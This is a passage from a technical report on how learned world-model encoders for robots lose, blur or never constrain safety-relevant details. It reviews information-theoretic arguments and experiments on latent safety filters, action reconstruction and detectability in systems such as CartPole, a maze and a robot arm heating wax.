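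Consistent with the theorem, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models on large sets of prompts, even with activations rounded to 8 bits. But the absence of collisions doesn't show that a model uses the differences between prompts. It is still an open question, according to *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), how the recoverable signal relates to the directions a model uses for prediction.

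### Why the theorem does not settle the matter for image encoders

Nikolaou and colleagues describe extending their proof to vision transformers as an open problem. Parts of the proof might carry over, because a digital camera also produces a finite number of different pictures. But other parts fail for components that world models often have.

Pooling, which replaces the values from several parts of a picture with one value, can make the third step fail. For example, an encoder might process each patch of a picture separately, without recording its position, and then average the results. Swapping two patches never changes the average, so a picture with a crack on the left shelf has the same latent state as one with the same crack on the right. Training can't separate them, because this is true for any weights.

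Other components are not real-analytic, so the first step fails. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several values, so the smaller ones can change without affecting the output. A fully connected layer of ReLU neurons can output all zeros for a whole range of inputs. Rounding a latent state to a short discrete code also maps whole ranges of states to the same code. These components can cause collisions with positive probability.

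A small latent state does not by itself invalidate the proof, since a single real number can distinguish any finite set of pictures. But computers store numbers with finite precision, and a small vector has less room to keep many pictures well apart. The theorem guarantees only that distances are greater than zero, not that they exceed some minimum.

*QuoVLA* (2026) extends the result to models that control robots from pictures and instructions. However, it assumes that the conversion of pictures into tokens is one-to-one on the inputs considered, which is what is in question for a world model that compresses pictures.

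### Hard to read: usable information

If the latent state still contains a detail, the next question is whether anything can use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, generalised mutual information to readers with limited abilities. Let V be the set of predictors that a reader can use, such as all linear ones. Each predictor f sees Z and assigns a probability to every value of Y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve:

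H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y|Z)]

Usable information is the amount by which seeing Z reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

H_V(Y) is the same minimum for predictors that do not see Z. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses encryption as an example. Encrypting a text makes its information unusable to a reader who cannot break the code, and decrypting the text makes the information usable again.

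An example with two points shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose half of all shelves are cracked, and one coordinate z of the latent state is +0.001 for a cracked shelf and −0.001 for a sound one. Anyone who knows z exactly knows whether the shelf is cracked, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Now suppose the reader has to estimate the probability of a crack with the formula

1 / (1 + exp(−wz − b))

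and its weight w can be at most 10. Training often penalizes large weights, so a limit like this is realistic. The best the reader can do is set w = 10 and b = 0, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.5025. The usable information is only 0.007 bits.

If an earlier step multiplies z by 1,000, the two values become +1 and −1, and the same kind of reader gets 0.9999 bits. The mutual information is still 1 bit. Processing can therefore raise usable information, as Xu and colleagues emphasise, but by the data-processing inequality it cannot raise mutual information. Many layers of a network work this way, making information already in the pixels easier for later layers to use.

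Amplifying z helps only if it happens before any noise is added. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to z first, even the best possible reader is right only 50.4% of the time, and multiplying by 1,000 afterwards doesn't help because it amplifies the noise just as much. If the system rounds z to two decimal places, both values become 0.00 and the information about the crack is lost.

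A planner that measures distances between vectors, like the one in LeWorldModel, can also miss information that the vectors contain. Two outcomes that differ only in this coordinate have a squared distance of 0.000004, compared with about 384 for two unrelated vectors with 192 coordinates of variance 1. The crack would therefore have almost no effect on the planner's choices, although a detector trained on the same vectors might find it. Researchers have observed such differences between methods of using latent states. They found near-identical latent states in a maze model, and a planner that succeeds where a linear controller fails.

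Measurements on image networks suggest that details often become hard to read. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tested nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each convolutional layer, they tried to reconstruct small patches of the layer's input from its output, mainly with a linear decoder. In seven of the nine networks, the share of the variance they could recover fell from nearly 100% at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last, excluding layers that process one position at a time.

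Spiridonov and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound, because wider decoders recovered more from layers that were narrow compared with their input. The figures therefore don't show that 60% to 90% was lost. Encoders of the same width trained specifically for reconstruction did better at nearly every layer, so width alone does not explain the low scores. The measure also gives most weight to whatever varies most, so a layer could score 99% and still lose a hairline crack that covers a few pixels.

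### Never constrained: situations outside the training data

The information bottleneck weights every situation by its probability, so moving a situation with probability zero to another latent state changes neither I(X;Z) nor I(Z;Y). The bottleneck encoder drops the hum of a ceiling fan because keeping it would increase I(X;Z) too much for what it adds to I(Z;Y). But if no training picture shows a fire, keeping fire distinct has no effect on the objective. Where the encoder puts a fire then depends on its architecture, its starting weights and what it learned from other pictures.

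The same is true in practice of a situation that has a small positive probability but is missing from the training set, as the rare warning lamp might be.

Some uncertainty estimation methods judge how familiar a picture is by measuring how far its features (the network's internal description of it) lie from those of the training pictures. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), citing van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020), describes a weakness of these methods called feature collapse, in which the network may map an unfamiliar picture onto the features of familiar ones. For example, an aisle full of smoke might get the features of a dusty aisle, and the robot would classify the scene as normal with high confidence.

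Good performance on ordinary tests does not rule this out. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) trained two small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The networks performed equally well, so test accuracy could not reveal the feature collapse.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues and Liu and colleagues (2020) responded with a condition on distances, which *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) summarises. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, the features f(x₁) and f(x₂) should satisfy

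L₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂‖x₁ − x₂‖

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound forces the features to change whenever the input does, which rules out feature collapse. The upper bound prevents small changes in the input from having huge effects. But a continuous encoder that turns 150,528 numbers into 192 cannot satisfy the lower bound for all pictures, because it has to merge some of them. Even where the bound holds, it protects a detail only in proportion to the number of pixels it changes and how much it changes them, so a thin crack gets little protection.

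Feature collapse can come from the training objective as well as from missing constraints. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) shows that the objective of one family of methods rewards moving the features of training inputs together. Unfamiliar inputs can then collapse because the network has learned to ignore the differences that would have set them apart. Rewarding the network for reconstructing its input does not reliably prevent this. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), some features collapsed completely despite a reconstruction term, probably in part because that term applies only to training images.

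A network can also preserve an unseen detail by chance. Spiridonov and colleagues found that inputs were easier to reconstruct from trained layers than from random ones in some architectures and harder in others, so training does not always make a network less sensitive to its input.

### Which meaning each premise needs

Taken literally, the compression premise requires exact loss, so an encoder that gives every situation its own latent state does not satisfy it. The shortfall premise requires a finite capacity, which a vector of real numbers has only if we specify its precision or the noise it must withstand. The 6,144-bit figure for LeWorldModel's vector assumes no noise. If the noise is as large as the signal in every coordinate, the vector can carry only about 96 bits, by the standard formula, ½ log₂(1 + 1) bits per coordinate.

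The selection premise holds under all three meanings. The training target can lead an encoder to merge two situations or to make the difference between them faint, and it does not constrain how the encoder represents situations missing from the data. The no-recovery premise holds only for lost details, because a better reader can recover a faint detail and an unseen situation may still have a distinct latent state.

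A later component may therefore still be able to use a detail that is hard to read. The strong conclusion, "no learned invariance is safe," is only vacuously true of a one-to-one encoder, because such an encoder has no invariances in the strict sense. To apply meaningfully to it, the conclusion must be about differences that the planner and the alarms cannot use.

Engineers could find out which case they have by preparing pairs of pictures that differ in one detail, such as the same shelf with and without a crack:

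1. Compare the two latent states at full precision. If they are identical, the encoder has lost the difference for that pair. Finding no identical pairs proves little about other pictures. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026), which ran such a check on models of genetic sequences, notes that a finite sample cannot establish that an encoder is one-to-one.
2. If the latent states differ, train detectors of increasing power on some of the pairs and test them on the rest, adding the noise and rounding that the real system would have. If a linear detector fails and a larger one succeeds, the crack is hard to read. If all of them fail, the crack may be lost, or the detectors may still be too weak.
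3. Check whether the training data include cracked shelves. If they do not, add some and retrain with the same objective. If the latent states then separate clearly, the old data had left the encoder unconstrained. If they do not, the cause is more likely the training target, the architecture or the capacity. It is worth repeating both training runs from several random starts, because chance alone can change which differences an encoder keeps.

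## Experiments on trained world models

Researchers have compared matched situations in this way on trained world models, mostly in tasks small enough that they know the full true state, such as a pole balanced on a cart or a ball in a maze. They can then change one detail and see whether the latent state, the plan or the robot's behaviour also changes. A single clear case of a good predictor losing a detail that matters is enough to refute the claim that good predictors keep whatever matters. But small cases cannot show how often larger models lose details, or whether more varied training data would prevent the loss.

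In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence, covering a model's predictions, planning, behaviour and operation in the field. The experiments described here provide evidence of the first three kinds at most. One group used a real robot arm, but none of the robots worked outside a laboratory.

### Brick patterns, road tiles and wallpaper

In an early example, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an encoder separately from the rest of the system to compress and rebuild video-game pictures. The rebuilt pictures included unimportant detailed brick patterns on the side walls in the shooting game Doom, but left out task-relevant road tiles in a car-racing game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that training without a task cannot, by definition, take account of what the task will need. They suggest training the encoder together with a model that predicts rewards,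 but warn that it might then need retraining for every new task.

That encoder was trained to reconstruct whole images. A JEPA is trained to predict the next latent state instead, and it can fail differently. Suppose every training clip shows a ball moving in front of wallpaper that differs from clip to clip. If the encoder represents only the wallpaper, the next latent state is perfectly predictable, because the wallpaper never changes within a clip. The encoder also gives different clips different codes, so it avoids the penalty against constant codes. Training can therefore reach the best possible score with a latent state that contains nothing about the ball.

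In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) found this failure on a toy dataset. Their JEPAs ignored unpredictable noise but failed when the background stayed the same over time, even with a large training set and careful tuning. They suggest that a model trained on dashboard videos might track the clouds and neglect the other cars, but they did not test this.

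*H-JEPA* (2026) objects that the analysis by Sobal and colleagues shows that a useless encoder can reach the best score, but not that training favors one. It sets out a stronger analysis that does not depend on a particular type of encoder or predictor, and uses it to argue for an extra training term that requires the latent states to reveal which action the agent took. Latent states that encode only a fixed background cannot meet this requirement. But its analysis does not distinguish a fixed background from a distraction that moves predictably, such as a clock or a fan.

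### A pole that falls in an unseen direction

A latent state can describe most of a scene but omit the one direction in which the system can fail. This omission is harder to notice than losing track of the ball entirely. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in systems that fall over unless continually corrected.

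They begin with linear systems, whose state x changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Baₜ

where a is the action and A and B are fixed matrices. Without any action, a small deviation along certain directions is multiplied by a constant factor λ at every step. The direction is unstable if λ is larger than 1 in size. In their smallest example, one direction has a factor of 1.25 and the other 0.85. After ten steps without correction, a deviation of one centimetre grows to 9.3 centimetres along the first direction and shrinks to 0.2 along the second.

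A controller that reads only the latent state can bring such a system to rest if and only if the encoder preserves every direction that does not decay on its own. Control engineers call this condition detectability. To see why it is necessary, suppose the encoder drops a direction v that grows by a factor of 1.25 at each step. Two runs that start from states differing by v have identical latent states, so the controller takes the same actions in both. The difference between the runs therefore keeps growing, and the controller cannot bring both to rest.

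Toso and colleagues prove that standard training does not guarantee this condition. The training they analyse combines next-step prediction with SIGReg, the kind of Gaussian penalty used in LeWorldModel. The proof constructs an encoder with the best possible score:

1. Let the encoder keep only the stable directions. Their future depends on their own present values and the actions, so a linear predictor can forecast them without error.
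2. Suppose the stable directions follow a bell curve in the data. Rescale them so that the latent states have exactly the distribution that SIGReg asks for.
3. Both parts of the training loss are now at their minimum, although the latent state contains none of the unstable directions.

This proves only that training could produce an encoder that discards the unstable direction. In the two-direction example, an encoder that kept only the unstable direction would also make perfect predictions, so the prediction loss alone doesn't favour either encoder. Which one training produces then depends on the data, where the starting positions vary 30 times as much along the stable direction as along the unstable one. Toso and colleagues argue that this is realistic, because a robot that avoids falling rarely records a large deviation in the unstable direction. When they trained a model with a one-number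 latent state on these data, the controller built on it failed to stabilise the system.

A one-number latent state has to drop some information about a two-dimensional system. In their main experiment, Toso and colleagues used a latent state large enough to avoid this limit. They used CartPole, a standard test in which a cart moves sideways to keep a pole upright. Four numbers describe the system's physical state, and the latent state had 192. The encoder received consecutive camera frames and the four exact numbers. The researchers trained the world models on 787 recorded runs and tested each model in ten trials of 300 steps.

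These experiments used three methods to choose actions. The linear controller approximates the trained predictor with a linear one near the upright position and computes a fixed rule from it. The sampling planner works much like LeWorldModel's. It uses 300 candidate sequences of ten steps and refines the best 30 over several rounds. The gradient planner repeatedly adjusts an action sequence to reduce the predicted distance to the goal.

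| Training | Linear controller | Sampling planner | Gradient planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction and SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Multi-step prediction and SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction and action reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-step prediction, SIGReg and action reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in action reconstruction, an extra training task in which a small network predicts which actions the agent took. Adding it raised the linear controller's success rate from 0% to 100%.

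But the sampling planner balanced the pole in every trial using the same SIGReg models with which the linear controller failed. Those models must have kept enough information about the falling pole to save it, though in a form that was hard to extract. For a robot that has to react with a simple linear rule, the practical result is the same as if the information had been lost.

Other tests by Toso and colleagues weaken the evidence that the encoder caused the 0% success rate. When the predictor received the last five actions instead of one, the linear controller's success with the multi-step SIGReg model rose from 0% to 40%. In another test, they replaced the pictures with the four exact numbers, which contained everything relevant. The linear controller still failed every time with a simple predictor trained on action reconstruction, but it succeeded in 80% of trials with a more powerful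 predictor. A linear controller can therefore fail because the predictor is inaccurate near the upright position, even if the encoder's input is complete.

An encoder that is too sensitive to small physical changes can also cause problems. Toso and colleagues tried two large pretrained image encoders, DINOv2 and iBOT, and trained only a small network on top of each. No version with DINOv2 produced a working linear controller. When the pole was near upright, DINOv2's code changed by 22 to 26 units for every unit of change in the physical state, compared with about one unit for iBOT. With DINOv2, the predictor had difficulty representing a motionless pole as motionless.

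These results come from one training run per setting, and ten trials are few. A controller with a true success rate of 31% would fail every trial in about one of every 40 sets of ten. The gap between 0% and 100% is too large to be explained by an unlucky set of trials, but different starting weights might have produced a different model.

The same pattern appeared in Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot that has to keep correcting its gait. Over 500 steps, a planner with access to the true simulator moved the robot forward 14.43 metres on average. With SIGReg models, the robot covered 0.06 metres after one-step training and 0.66 metres after multi-step training. With action reconstruction, it covered 9.15 metres. The differences were much smaller in a maze task with no unstable directions, where the sampling planner reached the goal in 90% of trials with a SIGReg model and in 90% to 100%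 with models trained on action reconstruction. The theory predicts this, since an encoder can safely drop directions in which errors die out.

### What action reconstruction protects

Toso and colleagues require their extra network to reconstruct every action in a short window from the window's first and last latent states. For linear systems, they prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the recorded actions are varied enough, the encoder preserves every direction that actions can reach within the window.

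With a fixed starting state, the final state depends only on the actions. If two different action sequences led to final states with the same code, the network would receive the same input for both and could not identify both sequences correctly. The encoder must therefore give different codes to any two final states that different action sequences could have produced.

A second theorem explains why this works especially well for unstable directions. The effect of an early action grows along an unstable direction and fades along a stable one, so over a long window the unstable directions show the effects of the actions most clearly. Perfect reconstruction is often impossible because it requires that the number of action values in the window not exceed the number of dimensions in either the latent state or the physical state. Toso and colleagues therefore use the reconstruction error as one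 term in the loss and don't require it to reach zero.

The guarantee covers only what the agent's actions can change. Rakelly and colleagues had already found that an encoder trained to identify a car's actions may drop the colour of a traffic light. An obstacle that the robot cannot move also falls outside the guarantee, and another group placed one in the path of a robot whose model was trained with action reconstruction.

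### Measuring how much a filter must refuse

A safety filter checks each action a planner proposes and replaces it with a backup if it looks unsafe. The filters studied here take only the latent state and the action as input.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, call a fiber (the set of situations that share a latent state) contaminated for an action if the action is safe in one of those situations and hazardous in another. Any filter that reads only the latent state must treat the action the same way in both, so it is wrong in at least one. If a designer sets the filter to accept very few hazards, more of its errors are refusals of safe actions, and the robot stops when it could have continued.

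Recorded data cannot show a contaminated fiber directly, because a real-valued latent state almost never takes the same value twice. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions (steps from one state to the next) whose cell also contains a hazard. The overlap suits binary labels ("safe" or "unsafe") better than the fiber defect, which measures how far true safety can fall within a fiber. With binary labels, the fiber defect reaches its maximum as soon as one fiber is contaminated.

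The overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse if it is to accept no recorded hazard. Suppose the data fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 20 |

The filter must reject every cell that contains a hazard. Cells B and C both do, so it must reject the 60 of the 100 safe transitions that fall in them. It can accept cell A, so it need not reject more than 60%, which equals the overlap. The same proof works for any number of cells.

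The example also shows a weakness of the measure, because a single hazard in cell B accounts for 50 of the 60 refusals. The result depends on cell size too. If the cells were small enough to hold one transition each, the overlap would be zero for every encoder. The measure is useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but is of little use for judging one encoder by itself.

### The block that the planner's model ignored

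Mootz and colleagues steered a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze. In each episode, they placed a block in one of the maze's seven open cells at random. The encoder received the ball's position and speed and two consecutive pictures. Only the pictures contained information about the block, which was plainly visible in them. Each action was a series of five pushes, and the backup action was to brake. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and about 17% of the actions were hazards.

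They compared three designs:

- Planner latent: the world model trains without safety labels, and a classifier learns to recognise hazards from its latent state.
- Jointly trained latent: the world model also learns to predict the safety labels, and the filter uses its latent state.
- Separate safety latent: a second encoder learns from the safety labels alone, and the filter uses its output while the planner keeps the original model.

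For each design, conformal calibration used a held-out set of hazards to set the filter's threshold so that the filter would rarely accept a new hazard. The target was to accept at most 2% of hazards, and all three filters came close to it.

The test of whether each latent state contained information about the block used 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in a pair had the same ball, speed, goal and action. They differed only in the block's position, which made the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates the pair if it refuses the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

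| Design | Overlap | Scene pairs separated | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | 96–97% | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Jointly trained latent | 94–96% | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety latent | 44–46% | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner latent failed on every pair. Its filter rejected both actions in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116. The two latent states of a pair were typically about 0.001% as far apart as those of unrelated hazard scenes. Some trace of the block therefore remained, but the trained classifier's score barely changed, and rounding to 16 bits would probably erase most of that trace.

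The planner latent had enough capacity to record the block's location. Recording which of seven cells contains the block takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, and the latent had 192 numbers. The separate safety latent retained the block in most cases with only 20 numbers, four of which repeated the ball's position and speed. For this hazard, the shortfall premise is false, and the selection premise explains the loss.

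The planner's model had already been trained with action reconstruction, which Toso and colleagues proposed as a repair for unstable directions, but this repair did not cover the block. The theorem gives no reason to expect that it would, because pushing the ball cannot change where the block is. The encoder also received the ball's position and speed directly, so it could infer the pushes without using the pictures.

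Training the planner's model with action reconstruction instead of SIGReg may have made this loss more likely. The block stays in place within an episode and changes between episodes, like the wallpaper that JEPAs tend to encode, so a SIGReg term might have led the encoder to record the block. Action reconstruction put little pressure on the model to fill the rest of its vector. This is a conjecture, since Mootz and colleagues did not train a version with SIGReg.

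Encoding the block would also have done little to reduce the prediction loss. The planner-latent filter accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused but only 1.8% of all hazards, so the walls must have caused most hazards. By a rough calculation made for this report, the block caused at most one hazard in eight, or about 2% of all transitions. A training set with many more collisions might have produced a different encoder.

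The same two figures show a problem with the calibration. The filter met its 2% target even though it could not detect the block at all. The target was an average over hazards, and the filter handled the common ones well enough to offset its failure on the rare one, so anyone who checked only the overall rate would have approved it.

Adding the safety labels to the world model's training helped little, and the jointly trained latent separated only 10% of the pairs. Mootz and colleagues tried only one label weight, in one training run, so a heavier weight might work better. The successful encoder also had a different architecture and learned to predict braking time, so the experiment doesn't show that training on labels alone explains its success.

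The refusal rate also depends on more than how much information the classifier receives. A classifier of the same design refused 26% of safe actions when given the true state of the maze, including the block's position, but only 16% when given the separate safety latent. It refused 56% when given only the ball's position and speed, but 30% when given the planner latent, which also gave it no usable information about the block. An encoder can therefore make a filter less cautious just by presenting the same facts in a form that a small classifier can use.

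Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the filter on the separate safety latent, it reached just as many goals, and only 6% of episodes ended against a wall and 1% against the block. The other two filters also prevented most collisions, but mainly by stopping the ball. In 61% and 68% of the episodes with a reachable goal, the ball neither collided with anything nor reached the goal.

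The planner's model trained without safety labels, so it had no labels identifying the block as a hazard. The researchers had anticipated the block and wrote labels that covered it, which they used to train the separate encoder. The experiment shows that a second encoder can recover a visible detail that the first one dropped, if somebody knows what to label. It did not test whether the same encoder would detect a different obstacle, such as a hole in the floor.

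### Heat that the camera could not see

A second encoder can recover only what the sensors recorded. Mootz and colleagues argue that two situations that produce the same observation must have the same latent state, whatever the encoder. If the camera never captures a detail, that detail is lost before any compression takes place.

In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) report experiments that involve both kinds of gap. They studied failures caused by heat, which an infrared camera measures directly and an ordinary colour camera shows only indirectly, if at all.

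In a simulation, a vehicle starts on a hot plate and has to leave before it burns. Kim and colleagues designed the colour pictures so that burn marks appear only after the vehicle has left the plate. They then trained a world model on these pictures and used its predictions to train a safety policy. The policy learned to stay on the plate, where the vehicle burned, because the colour pictures showed the damage only after the vehicle left. With infrared pictures as well, the policy learned to accelerate off the plate.

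Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the robot cannot tell from its observations whether it is in danger now. They distinguish it from a prediction gap, where the failure would be visible once it happened but the robot lacks the information to predict it.

To detect such gaps before deployment, they estimate how much an observation X tells the robot about the safety label Y, as a share of the label's total uncertainty:

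I(X;Y) / H(Y)

The score is 0 if the observation contains no information about safety and 1 if it fully determines the safety label. It comes from training a linear classifier on the output of a frozen image encoder and measuring how much the classifier's probabilities reduce uncertainty about the label. In the simulation, colour pictures scored 0.18 and infrared pictures 0.91. The gap in plain accuracy was much smaller, 86% versus 98%, because when most situations are safe, a classifier can often be right by always predicting "safe".

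Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hot plate and could lift the pan to prevent overheating. Colour pictures scored 0.22 and infrared pictures 0.80. The safety labels were computed from the infrared pictures, so a perfect classifier would score about 1 on them. The linear classifier missed about a fifth of the information, so a low score for a colour picture could mean either that the information is absent or that it is hard for the classifier to extract. The estimates for the wax also rest on only four test recordings.

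Kim and colleagues then built three safety filters for the arm and ran each of them 20 times:

| World model | Camera during training | Camera in use | Pan lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | Colour | Colour | 15% |
| Colour and infrared | Both | Both | 100% |
| Infrared in training only | Both | Colour | 100% |

The last model received colour pictures as input but was trained to reconstruct the infrared pictures as well. This training could not add information to the colour pictures. Its encoder's diagnostic score was 0.15, no better than before, but the arm lifted the pan every time.

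The improvement came from the rest of the model. Its latent state combines the current picture with a memory of earlier pictures and actions. That memory can hold clues that no single picture contains, such as how long the pan has been over the plate. Training the model to reconstruct infrared pictures rewarded it for using these clues and for learning how lifting affects the temperature. The colour-only model wrongly predicted a failure when it simulated raising the pan, so its safety policy left the pan where it was.

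Making the colour-only model more cautious would not have helped. In tests on recorded data, it almost never classified a dangerous state as safe, and it gave false alarms in 13% of cases. Its filter often intervened early enough, but the backup action was useless.

Some of the gap remained after the extra training. With an infrared camera, the filter intervened just before the wax overheated. Without one, it intervened at widely varying temperatures, usually too early, because the colour images did not show how hot the wax was. Training had recovered what the history of images and actions could reveal, and the timing remained imprecise because the infrared sensor was missing.

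Each trial ended when the arm lifted the pan or when the model's own classifier signalled a failure. Some colour-only trials may therefore have stopped while the wax was still safe, so the lift rate does not show how many pans overheated. Kim and colleagues also chose the best of several saved versions of each policy. They acknowledge that they picked tasks in which they could control what the sensors revealed, and that in a complex environment it is harder to tell whether a latent state lacks some information.

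Kim and colleagues studied a prediction gap with the same kind of arm pouring from an opaque bottle. A colour camera would show spilled rice, but it cannot show beforehand whether the bottle contains any. A touch sensor on the gripper can give a clue. They calibrated a filter with each set of sensors so that it would accept at most 12% of the actions that cause a spill. With touch, the filter could let the arm continue until the predicted probability of a spill reached 24%, but with only the camera it had to stop the arm at 2%.

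## When discarded detail is harmless

An encoder can safely ignore differences that don't affect whether anyone is harmed. Ignoring other differences may still be acceptable if they can reduce safety by at most a known amount, or if the robot always allows for the worst situation its latent state could represent.

Stating these conditions exactly requires a safety function h, which gives each situation x a number h(x). The number is zero or more if the situation is safe and negative if it is harmful. For a robot that must stay at least 20 centimetres from a wall, h(x) could be the robot's distance from the wall minus 20 centimetres.

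### Differences that affect neither motion nor harm

Suppose a robot pushes a red box across the floor, and somebody then paints the box green. Painting the box first and pushing it afterwards would have given the same result, so repainting is a symmetry of the box's motion. Write g for the change of colour and f(x,a) for the situation that follows when the robot takes action a in situation x. The symmetry condition is then

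f(gx, a) = g f(x, a)

Repainting is also a symmetry of the harm if h(gx) = h(x).

If both conditions hold, an encoder can merge x and gx without reducing safety. When the robot takes the same actions from x and from gx, the condition on motion ensures that the two runs differ only in colour at every later step. The condition on harm then ensures that they are equally safe at every step. Every plan is therefore as safe in one situation as in the other, so knowing which one it is in doesn't help the robot choose a safer plan.

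In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter that stops a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. They report that it also worked with bags in colours that were not in the training data. The bag's colour does not affect how the sweets move or whether they spill.

A detail that doesn't affect how a box moves can still matter for safety. Suppose a box has a metal casing and a lamp that turns red when the casing carries a dangerous voltage. The box slides the same way whether the lamp is red or green, so a designer who studied only recordings of sliding boxes, however many, would have no reason to think the colour matters. But anyone who touches the casing while the lamp is red gets a shock. The designer has to know that shocks count as harm and that the lamp warns of them before deciding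 whether the encoder can ignore the lamp's colour.

The proof also requires the same action to suit both situations. A corridor with a hole on the left is the mirror image of one with a hole on the right, and the same laws of motion apply in both. But the robot has to steer right in the first and left in the second, so an encoder that merges them loses essential information about which side the hole is on.

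Exact symmetries are rare in practice. For example, dark paint makes a box warmer in sunlight, and a new coat adds a few grams. Designers therefore need to know how much safety they lose when the two conditions hold only approximately.

### A failure that leaves no trace

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show that the loss can be unlimited. (Mootz and Akhavian also worked on the maze experiments.) They use a system with two variables:

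dx₁/dt = u

dx₂/dt = bx₁ − ax₂

The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so the latent state is z = x₁. The action u changes x₁ directly. If a is positive, x₂ tends to die out by itself, and if a is negative, it grows. As an illustration, x₁ could be a robot's position and x₂ the amount by which its battery is too hot. The safety function is

h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂

where ℓ is a positive number that measures how much the hidden variable matters.

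Suppose ℓ is 0.5, the robot stands still at x₁ = 0, and x₂ doubles every second. If x₂ starts at exactly zero, it stays there and h remains at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it reaches 2 after 7.6 seconds, when h falls to zero. After ten seconds h is about −4, and it keeps falling without limit.

The latent state, z, is zero throughout both runs, so a safety reading of 1 − z stays at 1. The latent model, dz/dt = u, is exact, so comparing its predictions with what happens reveals no error. Mootz and colleagues conclude that no monitor that uses only the latent state and the actions can detect the failure, even if it stores their entire history. Such a monitor receives the same input in the safe run and the unsafe one.

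This failure has three ingredients: the latent state never shows the hidden variable, the hidden variable grows, and safety keeps falling as it grows. Removing any of them helps:

- If x₂ has a small effect on x₁, through an extra term cx₂ in the first equation, the robot can calculate x₂ = (dz/dt − u)/c. With c = 0.01, however, this magnifies any measurement noise a hundredfold.
- If x₂ dies out by itself, it stays within a limited range as long as x₁ does.
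- If the damage levels off, the robot can allow for the maximum. For example, if ℓ tanh(x₂) replaces ℓx₂ in the safety function, the hidden variable can never reduce safety by more than ℓ. The robot is then safe as long as it keeps z at or below 1 − ℓ.

If h were 1 − x₁, the growth of x₂ would be harmless. The equations of motion and every recording of the latent state would be the same, so the designer could not tell the harmless case from the disastrous one by studying the model.

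### Detectability

Toso and colleagues applied a condition called detectability to the balancing pole. It requires anything that can never be inferred from the latent state to die out by itself. For safety, Mootz and colleagues need only a weaker condition, which they call safety-detectability. It allows a hidden direction to persist or grow as long as safety does not depend on it.

For linear systems with a linear safety function, a designer can check this before training a controller:

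1. Find the directions that affect the latent state neither now nor later.
2. Among these, find the ones that grow without any action.
3. Check that h does not change along them.

If the system passes, every properly calibrated latent filter guarantees a finite lower limit on true safety. If it fails, no continuous function of the latent state can provide that guarantee. A better controller would not help in that case, because it could not react to the hidden difference either. Both the pass and fail results require some technical conditions, such as a bounded set of starting points.

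The theorem does not cover hidden directions that neither grow nor die out. Mootz and colleagues give an example using CartPole, the pole-balancing test. In their version, the cart must also stay within two metres of the track's centre. They consider an encoder that keeps the pole's angle and its rate of change but drops the cart's position and speed. With the pole upright and no force applied, the frictionless cart rolls at constant speed.

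In two runs, the pole starts at the same slight angle. In the first, the cart starts at rest in the centre and leaves the track after 9.0 seconds. In the second, it starts 1.5 metres to one side, moving outwards at half a metre per second, and leaves after 1.8 seconds, at the opposite end from the first run. The latent states are identical throughout.

### How far safety can vary within a fiber

Detectability determines whether a guarantee can exist. How strong it is depends on the fiber defect, which is how far true safety can fall from one situation to another within the same fiber. To define it, Mootz and colleagues choose a reference situation x_z in each fiber. The fiber defect is then

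D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x)

over all situations x that share the latent state z and that the system can actually reach. Situations safer than the reference do not count, because they do no harm. If h is the same throughout the fiber, the defect is zero.

A latent filter computes a safety reading φ(z) from the latent state alone. Suppose the designer has calibrated it so that it never exceeds the true safety of the reference situation, φ(z) ≤ h(x_z). For any situation x in the fiber, it follows that

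h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D(z) ≥ φ(z) − D(z)

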